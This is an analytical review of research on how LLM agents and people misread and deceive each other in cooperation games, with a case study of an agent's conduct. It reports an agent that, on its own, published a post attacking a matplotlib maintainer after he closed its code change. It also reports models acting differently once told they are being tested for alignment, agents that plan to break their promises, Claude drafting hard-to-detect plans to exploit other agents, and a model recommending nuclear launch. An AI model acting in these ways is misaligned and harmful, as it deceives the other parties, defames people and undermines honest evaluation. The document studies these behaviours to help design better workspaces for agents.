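In the benchmark's arms-control scenarios, models had to choose whether to cooperate with an agreement, and GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 70% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added the option "None of the above" to a small sample of these prompts, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Some refusals in the main test may therefore have hidden a conditional offer, which a counterpart that saw only the refusal would have missed.

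*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports very different behavior from GPT-5.2. The prompt described a board game in which the model advised the only side with nuclear weapons. Launching them would win the game at once, and the opponent couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and the state of the game, even when its side was already winning. Misperception can't account for this, since the opponent posed no nuclear threat. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was the surest way to do so.

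Telling models the purpose of a test can instead make them less willing to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start one. Their average answer was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing.

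*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built on a simple two-player game. Two copies of a model played each story once and reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases. The results don't fit Payne's characterizations of his models. Gemini 3 Flash, his "madman", reached the best joint outcome in 85% of Stag Hunt stories, where cooperation is risky but best for both sides. GPT-5.2, which he found restrained when it had no deadline, did so in only 31%.

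Framing affected the results here too. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose that both get 3 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 point and the other gets 5, and in a crash each loses 10. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability p does better to go straight if

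5p − 10(1 − p) > 3p + (1 − p), or p > 11/13

The driver must be about 85% sure that the other will swerve, and a believable promise can make the driver that confident. If each driver trusts the other's promise and goes straight, they crash.

Cobben and colleagues found something similar when they tried to help six of the models cooperate. In the Chicken stories, crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players exchanged messages before choosing, and to 38% when they had a contract. When told that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. They had understood the cooperative signal and exploited it, as GPT-5.2's rivals had exploited its restraint. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each player worked much better, raising the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points.

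## How people and AI agents misread each other

People also exploit cooperation they have understood, and they do so more readily when their partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found this in single-round games without communication. According to the summary of their result in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), participants expected an AI to cooperate as often as a person would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

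These participants expected the machine to cooperate and defected to get the higher payoff. Other people might defect because they expect the machine to defect, and their move would look the same. A more convincing promise to cooperate would reassure them, but it would also tempt people who want to exploit the machine. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to find out what people expect the machine to do.

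### One model behind three labels

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how a partner's supposed identity changes the way people interpret its moves. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 played the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, for 50 rounds against each of three partners. The researchers described one partner as a person, one as a program that followed rules written by experts, and one as an LLM agent. All three were really GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

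| Label | All participants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.0% | 58.4% | about 50% |
| Rule-based AI | 47.5% | 42.4% | 52.7% |
| LLM agent | 47.7% | 51.1% | about 44% |

The table shows how often participants cooperated. The two approximate figures are calculated from the overall averages, which cover 15 men and 15 women. For women with the LLM agent, the paper gives 42.4%, which doesn't fit its own average and repeats the men's figure for the rule-based AI. Participants cooperated about six percentage points more with a supposed person than with either AI, mainly because the men did. The women cooperated most with the rule-based AI. Groups of 15 are too small to tell whether this difference between men and women would recur.

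In interviews, participants attributed very different motives to the two machines. One participant felt nothing when the rule-based AI defected, because "it's just the fixed choices of code". Another said that this AI couldn't earn any money and was only following its developers' strategy. But when the supposed LLM defected, participants felt betrayed. One said it was "very clever" and that its defection in the final round had made him very angry. When asked which machine they condemned more for a betrayal, 25 of the 30 participants chose the LLM.

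The same model made both sets of moves, so much of the difference must come from the label. Yet people cooperated almost equally with the two machines on average, even though they blamed one far more than the other.

Some participants defected early against the rule-based AI to discover its pattern. The researchers gave the model each participant's choice after every round, so this test could change how it played. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. A participant who provoked a similar response could have concluded that the program was built to defect.

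These participants reasonably expected their partner to follow rules, because the researchers had misinformed them. But they were wrong to assume that a rule-based program doesn't respond to its partner's moves, since even tit-for-tat defects whenever its partner has just defected. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the model cooperated under each label, so it is unclear how many of these tests backfired.

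They also report that participants showed more tolerance when restoring trust with the supposed person, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.36 for the LLM. This measure counts the partner's friendly moves before cooperation resumes. It does not record how the participant responded to each move, so it is not direct evidence of how people receive a machine's attempts to restore cooperation. A higher score could mean that people were more willing to accept friendly moves, or that they wanted more of them before they forgave.

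### Defecting against a partner that would have cooperated

Anwar and Georgalos told their 234 participants the truth about their partners. Each participant played seven games, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Every round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The AI had no memory of earlier games.

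| Partner | Chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

In games without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round at least 98% of the time. Human participants defected in 42% of first rounds. When cooperation broke down in these games, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time.

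At first sight, this looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. But repetition changes what exploitation is worth. Suppose a participant is choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting for good. These are the average points for a game against three kinds of partner:

| Participant's plan | Partner cooperates but retaliates | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
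|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 150 | 68 | 150 |
| Defect throughout | 105 | 85 | 185 |

Defecting throughout earns more only if the partner always defects or never retaliates. GPT-5.2 did neither, and its moves without chat most closely fitted tit-for-tat, so a participant who understood this and wanted the most money would have cooperated. Many of those who defected may therefore have misread the AI, expecting it either to always defect or to never retaliate.

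The suspicious participants must have been very suspicious. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates but retaliates, and the only alternative is one that always defects, cooperating is better when

150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p), or p > 17/62

That is about 0.27. Anyone who gave the AI even a one-in-three chance of returning cooperation should have tried it.

Some participants may have understood all this and still wanted to beat the machine. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns fewer points than one who cooperates, but finishes 37 points ahead of the partner. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 63% of participants were more eager to outscore the LLM than to outscore the rule-based AI.

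Experience seems to have corrected some of the misreadings. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three. People may have gradually learned that the AI would return their cooperation, though people also tend to cooperate more as they gain experience with human partners. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, so it is impossible to say how many misread the AI and how many exploited it. They suggest asking in future work.

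### What a conversation changed

A single chat before the game produced nearly all of the increase in cooperation. The share of participants whose moves best fitted constant defection fell from 40% to 2%. About a third of participants' contributions before a game asked about strategy. When the AI stated a rule for the game, it was almost always to return cooperation and retaliate against defection. Hearing this rule would have corrected both the belief that the AI was an enemy and the belief that it was a pushover.

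The chat also let people make promises, and they may have cooperated because they felt bound by them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these promises from the effect of what people learned about the AI. The groups also played in different cities. Those who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those without chat and those with human partners were in Birmingham. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 percentage points, but it could more easily explain why people cooperated eight points more with the AI than with each other, a gap that shrank to three points in the last three games.

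Chat may have made some people too trusting of the AI. When participants could talk with their partner before every round, unconditional cooperation was the best fit for 40% of those with an AI partner and 15% of those with a human partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common best fit among those with a human partner. But these two strategies differ only after a defection, and fewer than one in six rounds in the chat games with the AI came after a defection, so the classifications are uncertain.

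Taking the AI at its word could also mislead people. Anwar and Georgalos report that players nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. Their figures indicate that most of these threats came from the AI, although they present the result as a finding about the participants. In games with chat before every round, people made threats in 1.6% of their 849 contributions, or about 14 times. The one-half estimate is based on 108 threats, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of them and carried out between 43% and 57% of those it made. It may have relented because the players could talk again before each move. A person who believed every threat would have overestimated how severely the model would respond.

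### How GPT-5.2 treated people

GPT-5.2 almost always opened these games by trusting people, even though its own score depended on them. This is compatible with the finding by Yan and colleagues that the same model predicted people would return less money than they really do. With these payoffs, even a quite pessimistic player does best to open with cooperation, as long as it sees at least a 0.27 chance that its partner will cooperate.

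Without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always punished a defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six cases in ten it kept punishing until the game ended. People punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds on average. Some of the difference may be due to people continuing to defect, because a tit-for-tat player defects for as long as its partner does. Still, someone who defected once out of curiosity could easily have spent much of a five-round game trying to restore cooperation.

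None of this shows what motive the model attributed to a person who defected. The models that Wu and Shi found charitable also had no work of their own at stake. In February 2026, an agent with its own work at stake was involved in an incident on a public software project.

### The matplotlib incident

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used its account, crabby-rathbun (2026), to submit a change that would replace a slow function with a faster one in three places. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. He later called this "routine" (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026).

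In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the request. The project requires a person to be involved in any new code contribution, to limit the work for volunteers, and it had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have needed to make it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, but that was not why he closed the request.

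The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It explained its reasoning in a follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It quoted the closing comment, "this issue is intended for human contributors", and noted that nobody had reviewed the code. It concluded that Shambaugh was "threatened by AI" and was protecting his ego. It had searched his record and found that the project had accepted a change of his that made some code 25% faster, while the agent's own change was expected to give a 36% speedup. It called this hypocrisy and its own post a "counterattack".

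The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it, not because of the code. If his account is accurate, the agent was wrong about why that mattered to him. The record it had found of his own improvements could not settle the question, because an experienced maintainer will have made plenty of them whether he saves easy tasks for beginners or resents AI.

The closure was no better as evidence of resentment. Suppose that one maintainer in 20 resents AI contributors and would close a request like this 95% of the time. If the agent expects the other 19 to close a useful change only 5% of the time, then after a closure it will estimate a 50% chance of resentment. If it knows that the project's rules would lead the other 19 to close the request 95% of the time too, its estimate will stay at 5%.

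Shambaugh wrote his explanation after the attack, when he had reason to defend himself. But part of it rests on the task's "Good first issue" label (Willison, 2026), which the agent could have seen before it started.

It is harder to know whether the agent believed its own accusation. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and a charge of insecurity could do that whether or not the agent believed it. The accusation did persuade others. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

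Knowing that an AI had written the hostile post helped Shambaugh interpret it. He writes that he understood it was not the work of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. Someone who thought MJ Rathbun was human could reasonably have been frightened.

### The operator's part

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own online accounts. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement along with the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to be an asshole. Another instruction, under the heading "Don't stand down", was not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" the agent.

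The operator claims to have given little guidance beyond this, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Read literally, one line of the statement means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not". However, the operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The agent's job therefore included publishing a post about the closure, even if it did not include attacking anyone.

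Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI. The agent's activity supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, and he argues that no person could have done the research and writing by hand so quickly. This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the operator could have sent a message at any time.

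Even if the agent acted alone, it may have been following its personality file. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, and the agent could edit the file itself. With that line in place, the agent might have attacked Shambaugh even if it had accepted that he was saving the task for beginners, as long as it thought its code deserved to be merged. It is therefore unclear whether the misreading caused the attack or only gave the agent an argument to use in it.

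Repeating the episode without the line would help to settle this, but the operator had switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify which one wrote the post. The case is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. It also can't show how often agents react this way, because agents that accept a rejection and move on don't make the news. It does show that an agent working in public with fairly mild instructions can attribute a routine decision to malice, and probably act on that without anyone telling it to.

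### Opposite mistakes about the same thing

The participants who talked about fixed code and the agent that wrote about a threatened ego were both wrong about how much another party's behaviour depended on them. The participants thought their partner would play the same way whatever they did, but it was receiving their every move. The agent took the closure personally, though a maintainer following the project's rules would have given the same answer to any AI that attempted that task without a person involved.

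Each mistake can keep a conflict going. A person who thinks a machine's defections are fixed has no reason to try cooperating again, but if the machine is playing tit-for-tat, it will keep defecting until she cooperates. An agent that mistakes a procedure for a personal slight will look for evidence about the person, as MJ Rathbun did, and may never read the rule.

Neither mistake is universal. Participants who saw one partner as only code interpreted another's behavior as betrayal, and GPT-5.2 seldom started a conflict with anyone. The evidence for the contrast comes from interviews with 30 people, whom the researchers had misled, and from a single agent with a combative personality file. The contrast may depend more on what each side has been told about the other than on any lasting difference between people and machines.

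Both mistakes are also fairly easy to check for. A person can change her own move and see whether the machine's next move changes too. The agent could have looked at how matplotlib treated other AI contributions to tasks for beginners, which would have been better evidence about the closure than Shambaugh's own record.

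## How cooperative intent can be made believable

An agent that gave every partner the benefit of the doubt would never mistake a cooperative move for an attack, but any partner could exploit it. Some parties practice false cooperation, using cooperative words or acts to prepare a defection. Teaching agents to trust more would therefore make them misread fewer cooperative moves but fall for false cooperation more often. Reducing both errors requires signals that honest parties can send and dishonest ones can't or won't copy.

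### Promises that agents plan to break

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended move to the others, and then chose its real move in private. After seeing the results, it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it saw these ratings when it planned the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

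One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member orders a cheap or an expensive meal. The expensive meal is always the better choice for the person ordering it, because the others pay most of the extra cost. But each member gets only 2 points if everyone orders the expensive meal, and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, including at least 90% in each of the ten rounds. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements and Claude kept all 1,000 of its own. But Claude broke 61.9% in a game where one volunteer has to take a loss to save the whole group.

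Agents had usually planned the deception. In the conditions where they broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the broken ones followed a private plan to announce one move and make another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect what produced the move. The prompts may also have suggested the deception, because they required each agent to give its planned move and its announcement separately.

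In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation where they could talk freely and the prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for mixed groups. Agents evidently deceive even when the prompt doesn't mention deception. But the ranking is odd if they deceive to gain an advantage, because agents that share a goal have the least to gain.

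A broken announcement can hide cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points. The GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap meal, but all five ordered the expensive one, so the promises misled no one into cooperating and each agent got 2 points.

False promises did more damage in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that bind no one and don't directly change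 payoffs. But in the all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one anyway. Llama may order the cheap meal whatever the others announce, which would make it equally easy to exploit.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, almost 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but they were no more cooperative than before, and everyone still got 2 points a round.

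### One deceiver in a group

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tests how agents respond to a partner whose promises are always false. Four players, each a different model, broadcast one word and then choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points; otherwise, those who hunt the stag get nothing. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3. The researchers had one player always broadcast "stag" and then hunt a hare.

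The other players hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. After the first round they had good evidence that the hunt would fail, and each further attempt lost them 3 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting permanently after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. Models that stopped averaged 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that kept trying.

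El Mir and colleagues write that the agents detected the betrayal within one round but failed to adapt as a group. However, Qwen and Llama, which persisted, mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their written reasoning, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave up. Many of the agents that persisted may therefore not have detected the betrayal. The division between models that persist and models that give up is also less stable than the researchers suggest. GPT-4o gave up in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

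In another version, the deceiver hunted the stag half the time. An agent should join the hunt only if the chance that all three others will join is above 0.3, because a 0.3 chance of 10 points is worth the same as the 3 points from a hare. With this deceiver, the other two honest agents would have to join at the same time in more than 60% of rounds. By the fifth round, the deceiver's behavior had made the honest agents unreliable to each other, and they hunted the stag only 48% of the time. If they chose independently, the chance that an honest agent's three partners would all join was about 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.48, or 0.12, so giving up had become sensible.

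A deceiver can also exhaust a resource that others depend on. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) gave one of four agents in a simulated fishery a plan for exploiting the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted plans for six strategies, including false promises, threats and open greed. It scored the plans partly on how persuasive and hard to detect they were, then revised the best one after every round. Without an exploiter, groups of GPT-4.1 mini agents kept the fish stock alive for all 12 rounds of every run. With an exploiter, the stock lasted an average of 5.2 rounds and never survived all 12. It lasted slightly longer in groups of GPT-5 mini agents with an exploiter, an average of 6.0 rounds.

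These averages cover all six strategies. Openly greedy agents emptied the lake much faster than agents that made false promises, so the others have longer to notice a deceiver. Groups of Mistral 7B, a weak model, exhausted the stock after about one round with or without an exploiter.

One of the six strategies was punishment. In a sample plan, the agent cooperates until somebody takes more than 8 units, then takes 40 in every round after that. An honest agent following this rule could ruin a shared lake because it mistook one accident for greed.

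Human readers who knew which strategy to look for recognised it in 29 of 30 conversations. This confirms that the agents carried out their plans, but the other agents in the fishery did not know what to look for.

### Believing liars and following majorities

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could spot a liar without a hint. A model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. If one scout said the coast road was slow and two others said it was fast, the model could doubt the first and ignore it later.

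As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, but nobody had warned the models that a scout might be unreliable. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 forgave a defection only after a sentence in its prompt mentioned mistakes. A similar sentence about lies might help here.

In a second test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. Suppose four agents are hiring. They all know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. Each agent sees more facts for Ann, but together they have four for Ben and three for Ann. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts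 was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly must have failed to share the private facts or to give them enough weight.

The two tests need opposite corrections. The lying scout and the agent with a decisive private fact both contradict the majority, but the majority is right about the scout and wrong about the candidate. An agent that became more sceptical of lone dissenters would do better in the first test and worse in the second. Anthropic argues that people manage this conflict with institutions as well as good judgement. For example, liars risk their reputations, and courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no reputation to lose or court to appeal to.

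### When stated intentions are enough

Talk is most credible when a speaker has nothing to gain by lying. Two questions help to decide whether to believe a promise to cooperate. Would the speaker want to keep it if the listener believed it? And would a speaker who meant to defect want the listener to believe it? The table gives the points a speaker would get in three games:

| Game | Keeps a promise the listener believes | Defects, and the listener believed the promise | Defects, and the listener did not |
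|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt used by El Mir and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, a player who intends to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others believe, so it has no reason to promise to hunt stag. In the assurance game, an honest player would keep its promise to cooperate, but a player who meant to defect would make the same promise to gain an extra point. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores the most points by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

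The evidence roughly follows this order. El Mir and colleagues cite earlier work in which a one-word broadcast raised cooperation in a Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. The models in *When Agents Lie* also became more honest in Weakest Link, where a player who plans to make little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to make more. Llama broke 72% of its announcements in the first round and 10% in the last. By contrast, when Anthropic's agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all defected at the same time.

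Incentives don't explain every lie. El Mir's deceiver got 3 points whether or not anyone believed it, and lied because the experimenters made it lie. A faulty or malicious agent could also lie when it has nothing to gain.

Talk can also reduce harm without ending a conflict. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents built industry and weapons, attacked their neighbours and drew on a shared environment. If the environment was exhausted, everyone lost. Letting agents declare their next attack lowered the risk of extinction but did not stop the fighting. Some agents made false declarations even when they had not been given permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffs and diversions, and had less effect on outright betrayal.

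Talking should often clear up a true misreading, because both sides want to cooperate. In the spreadsheet example, a one-line note explaining that the agent had merged duplicates might have prevented the lockout. But the agent that lost its rows could not be sure the other agent wanted to cooperate, since a saboteur could leave the same note. It could check the note against the file's history, and a claim that is easy to check can persuade even a suspicious reader.

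### Gestures that only a trustworthy party would make

When a listener can't check a promise, the speaker can offer a costly signal, an act that a party with bad intent would lose or risk too much by imitating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and used the model to explain how Soviet concessions in the late 1980s won over Western governments. In his model, neither party knows whether the other is trustworthy and prefers mutual cooperation, or untrustworthy and prefers to exploit its partner.

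A simplified version uses payoffs from earlier examples. Trustworthy parties have the payoffs of the assurance game, so they get 3 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploiting a cooperator. Untrustworthy parties have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so they get 5 for exploiting a cooperator. Either type gets 1 point if both parties defect and nothing for cooperating alone. Each party believes the other is trustworthy with probability p. In a single round, a trustworthy party would cooperate only if p were above one half.

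The game can be split into two rounds, with a share s of the stakes in the first and the rest in the second. A trustworthy party cooperates in the first round, and cooperates in the second only if its partner cooperated in the first. An untrustworthy party defects in both. This pattern lasts only if neither kind of party can gain by imitating the other.

A trustworthy party that cooperates first gets 3 points if its partner is also trustworthy. Otherwise it loses the first round and gets 1 − s from mutual defection in the second. If it defects first, it averages 1 + ps. It will make the gesture if

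3p + (1 − p)(1 − s) ≥ 1 + ps, or s ≤ 2p

An untrustworthy party that defects from the start averages 1 + 4ps. If it fakes the gesture and then defects, it gets 3s + 5(1 − s) from a trustworthy partner and 1 − s from an untrustworthy one. It will not bother to fake if

1 + 4ps ≥ p(5 − 2s) + (1 − p)(1 − s), or s ≥ 4p/(1 + 5p)

With p = 0.3, the first round must therefore carry between 48% and 60% of the stakes. These are the average points for three sizes of gesture:

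| Share of stakes in first round | Trustworthy party cooperates first | Trustworthy party defects | Untrustworthy party fakes the gesture | Untrustworthy party defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.46 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.96 |

If the first round carries 20% of the stakes, both trustworthy and untrustworthy parties make the gesture, so it doesn't help a partner tell them apart. At 80%, neither makes it, because a trustworthy party would risk too much. At 50%, only a trustworthy party makes it, so its partner can safely cooperate in the second round. Splitting the stakes this way lets trustworthy parties start cooperating when p is as low as 0.2.

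The gesture works because an untrustworthy party has to pass up a chance to exploit its partner now. Simply giving something up would not work with these payoffs. In a single full-sized game, winning the partner's trust is worth 2 points to a trustworthy party (3 rather than 1) and 4 to an untrustworthy one (5 rather than 1), so the untrustworthy party would be willing to give up at least as much.

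A gesture that is too small can mislead. In Payne's nuclear simulation, Claude Sonnet 4's rivals took its honesty at low stakes as a guide to its conduct at high stakes. The range of suitable gestures is narrow, and the parties can find it only if they roughly agree about the payoffs. An execution error in the first round would also make a trustworthy party look untrustworthy. It is unclear what counts as a sacrifice for an LLM agent. An agent that gave up its editing rights would sacrifice nothing if a copy of it kept the same rights. Anthropic points out that an agent can be copied or given a new purpose at will, so rules that evolved for people may not carry over.

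### Apologies that cost enough

The same reasoning applies after a defection. An apology is useful if a party that defected by mistake will make it and a deliberate exploiter will not. In simulations by The Anh Han and colleagues, reported in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), apologies sustained cooperation only if the apologizer gave up enough of its payoff.

Suppose that, in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a player that apologises also transfers *a* points to the victim. A player that defects against a cooperator and then apologises gets 5 − *a* points, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If *a* is less than 2, the player can gain by defecting and apologising every round. If *a* is 2, it does no better than by cooperating. If *a* is 3, the victim also recovers everything it lost, and the defector is left with 2 points.

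An honest player must still gain more from an apology than it gives up. After a slip, two tit-for-tat players each average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If an apology would restore cooperation, giving up 2 points for it is worthwhile when more than four rounds remain, and giving up 3 is worthwhile when more than six remain. In a short relationship, an honest player may therefore decide against apologizing and be mistaken for an exploiter.

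Ufeoshi and colleagues found that, for two of the models they tested, even an apology with a payment didn't guarantee forgiveness. After a perception error, the accused player doesn't apologize, because it did cooperate. Its partner expects a payment, so the silence looks like further evidence of bad faith. To avoid this, the partner could report what it saw before demanding compensation or retaliating, and let the accused player produce its own record.

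### Contracts, reputations and mediators

An enforced contract can make intent matter less. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma to give the victim 3 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so an agent can cooperate without judging its partner's motives.

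A contract needs an enforcer who sees the moves correctly and collects the payments. If the enforcer mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it punishes the wrong party and may start a new dispute. A contract can also encourage misplaced confidence. In the Chicken stories tested by Cobben and colleagues, crashes were more common with a contract than without one.

Reputation lets an agent learn from other agents' experience of its partner, which matters because many forgiving strategies rely on repeated dealings with the same player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation among LLM agents and found, as Shi and colleagues report, that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates when agents' partners vary. It measured whether agents cooperated, not whether they kept their word, so it can't show which mechanism makes promises more truthful.

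Some evidence suggests that a record of kept promises helps. In the game about industry and weapons, Bhandary and colleagues let agents see how well their neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions, which reduced the damage to the shared environment. Showing agents the environment's current state also reduced the damage, but this is a different remedy, because an agent that can see the environment running out has a reason to hold back even if it trusts nobody.

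A reputation record can also mislead. The honest defectors in the Diner's Dilemma would score well on promise-keeping, although they cooperated with no one, and a list of past deceptions like the one in Payne's simulation can include accidents. A better record would count kept promises and cooperative moves separately, and mark known accidents. It would also need to follow an agent across accounts, or an agent with a bad reputation could start over with a new account.

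With a mediator like the one that worked well in the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, players don't have to interpret each other's promises, because each has to trust only the mediator. But a dishonest mediator can mislead them all at once.

El Mir and colleagues found a hint of this when three agents could each see only the messages of a fourth, central agent. Honest agents hunted the stag 13% of the time when the central agent was the deceiver and 28% when the deceiver was one of the others. Both rates are low, and the group could not succeed either way. The central agent also only broadcast a message and gave no advice, so this is weak evidence about mediation.

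### Designing the workspace

People who deploy agents can prevent some misreadings by choosing what the agents can see and do. The simplest measure is to tell each agent that others are present and what those others have been asked to do. This provides the explanation that agents in the codebase experiment took so long to find, though the measure's effect on such conflicts is still untested.

Partial information may backfire. In some trials without a deceiver, El Mir and colleagues limited which messages each agent could see:

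| What agents could see | All four hunted the stag, limits disclosed | All four hunted the stag, limits not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Only two neighbours' messages | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central agent's messages (the central agent saw all) | 0% | 80% |

The researchers suggest that agents became suspicious when they learned of other players whose messages they could not see. But the undisclosed version also left out the number of players, and it raised cooperation even when every message was visible, so some of the difference must come from other changes to the prompt. The result still suggests that warning agents about hidden parties could do more harm than good unless they are also told what those parties want. Hiding the limits on what agents can see is a poor alternative in a real workspace, where an agent may discover the other parties when its work disappears.

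Another measure is a record that agents can't alter, showing which agent made each change. The models in Anthropic's scout test could learn to ignore the liar only because they knew which scout had sent each report. In the codebase, a reliable record would have made it harder for agents to pass off malicious code as a rival's work. Each entry should also include the instruction or rule behind the change, because knowing who made a change doesn't explain why they made it. MJ Rathbun knew who had closed its request but misjudged the reason. Neither the scout test nor the codebase experiment compared agents with and without such a record.

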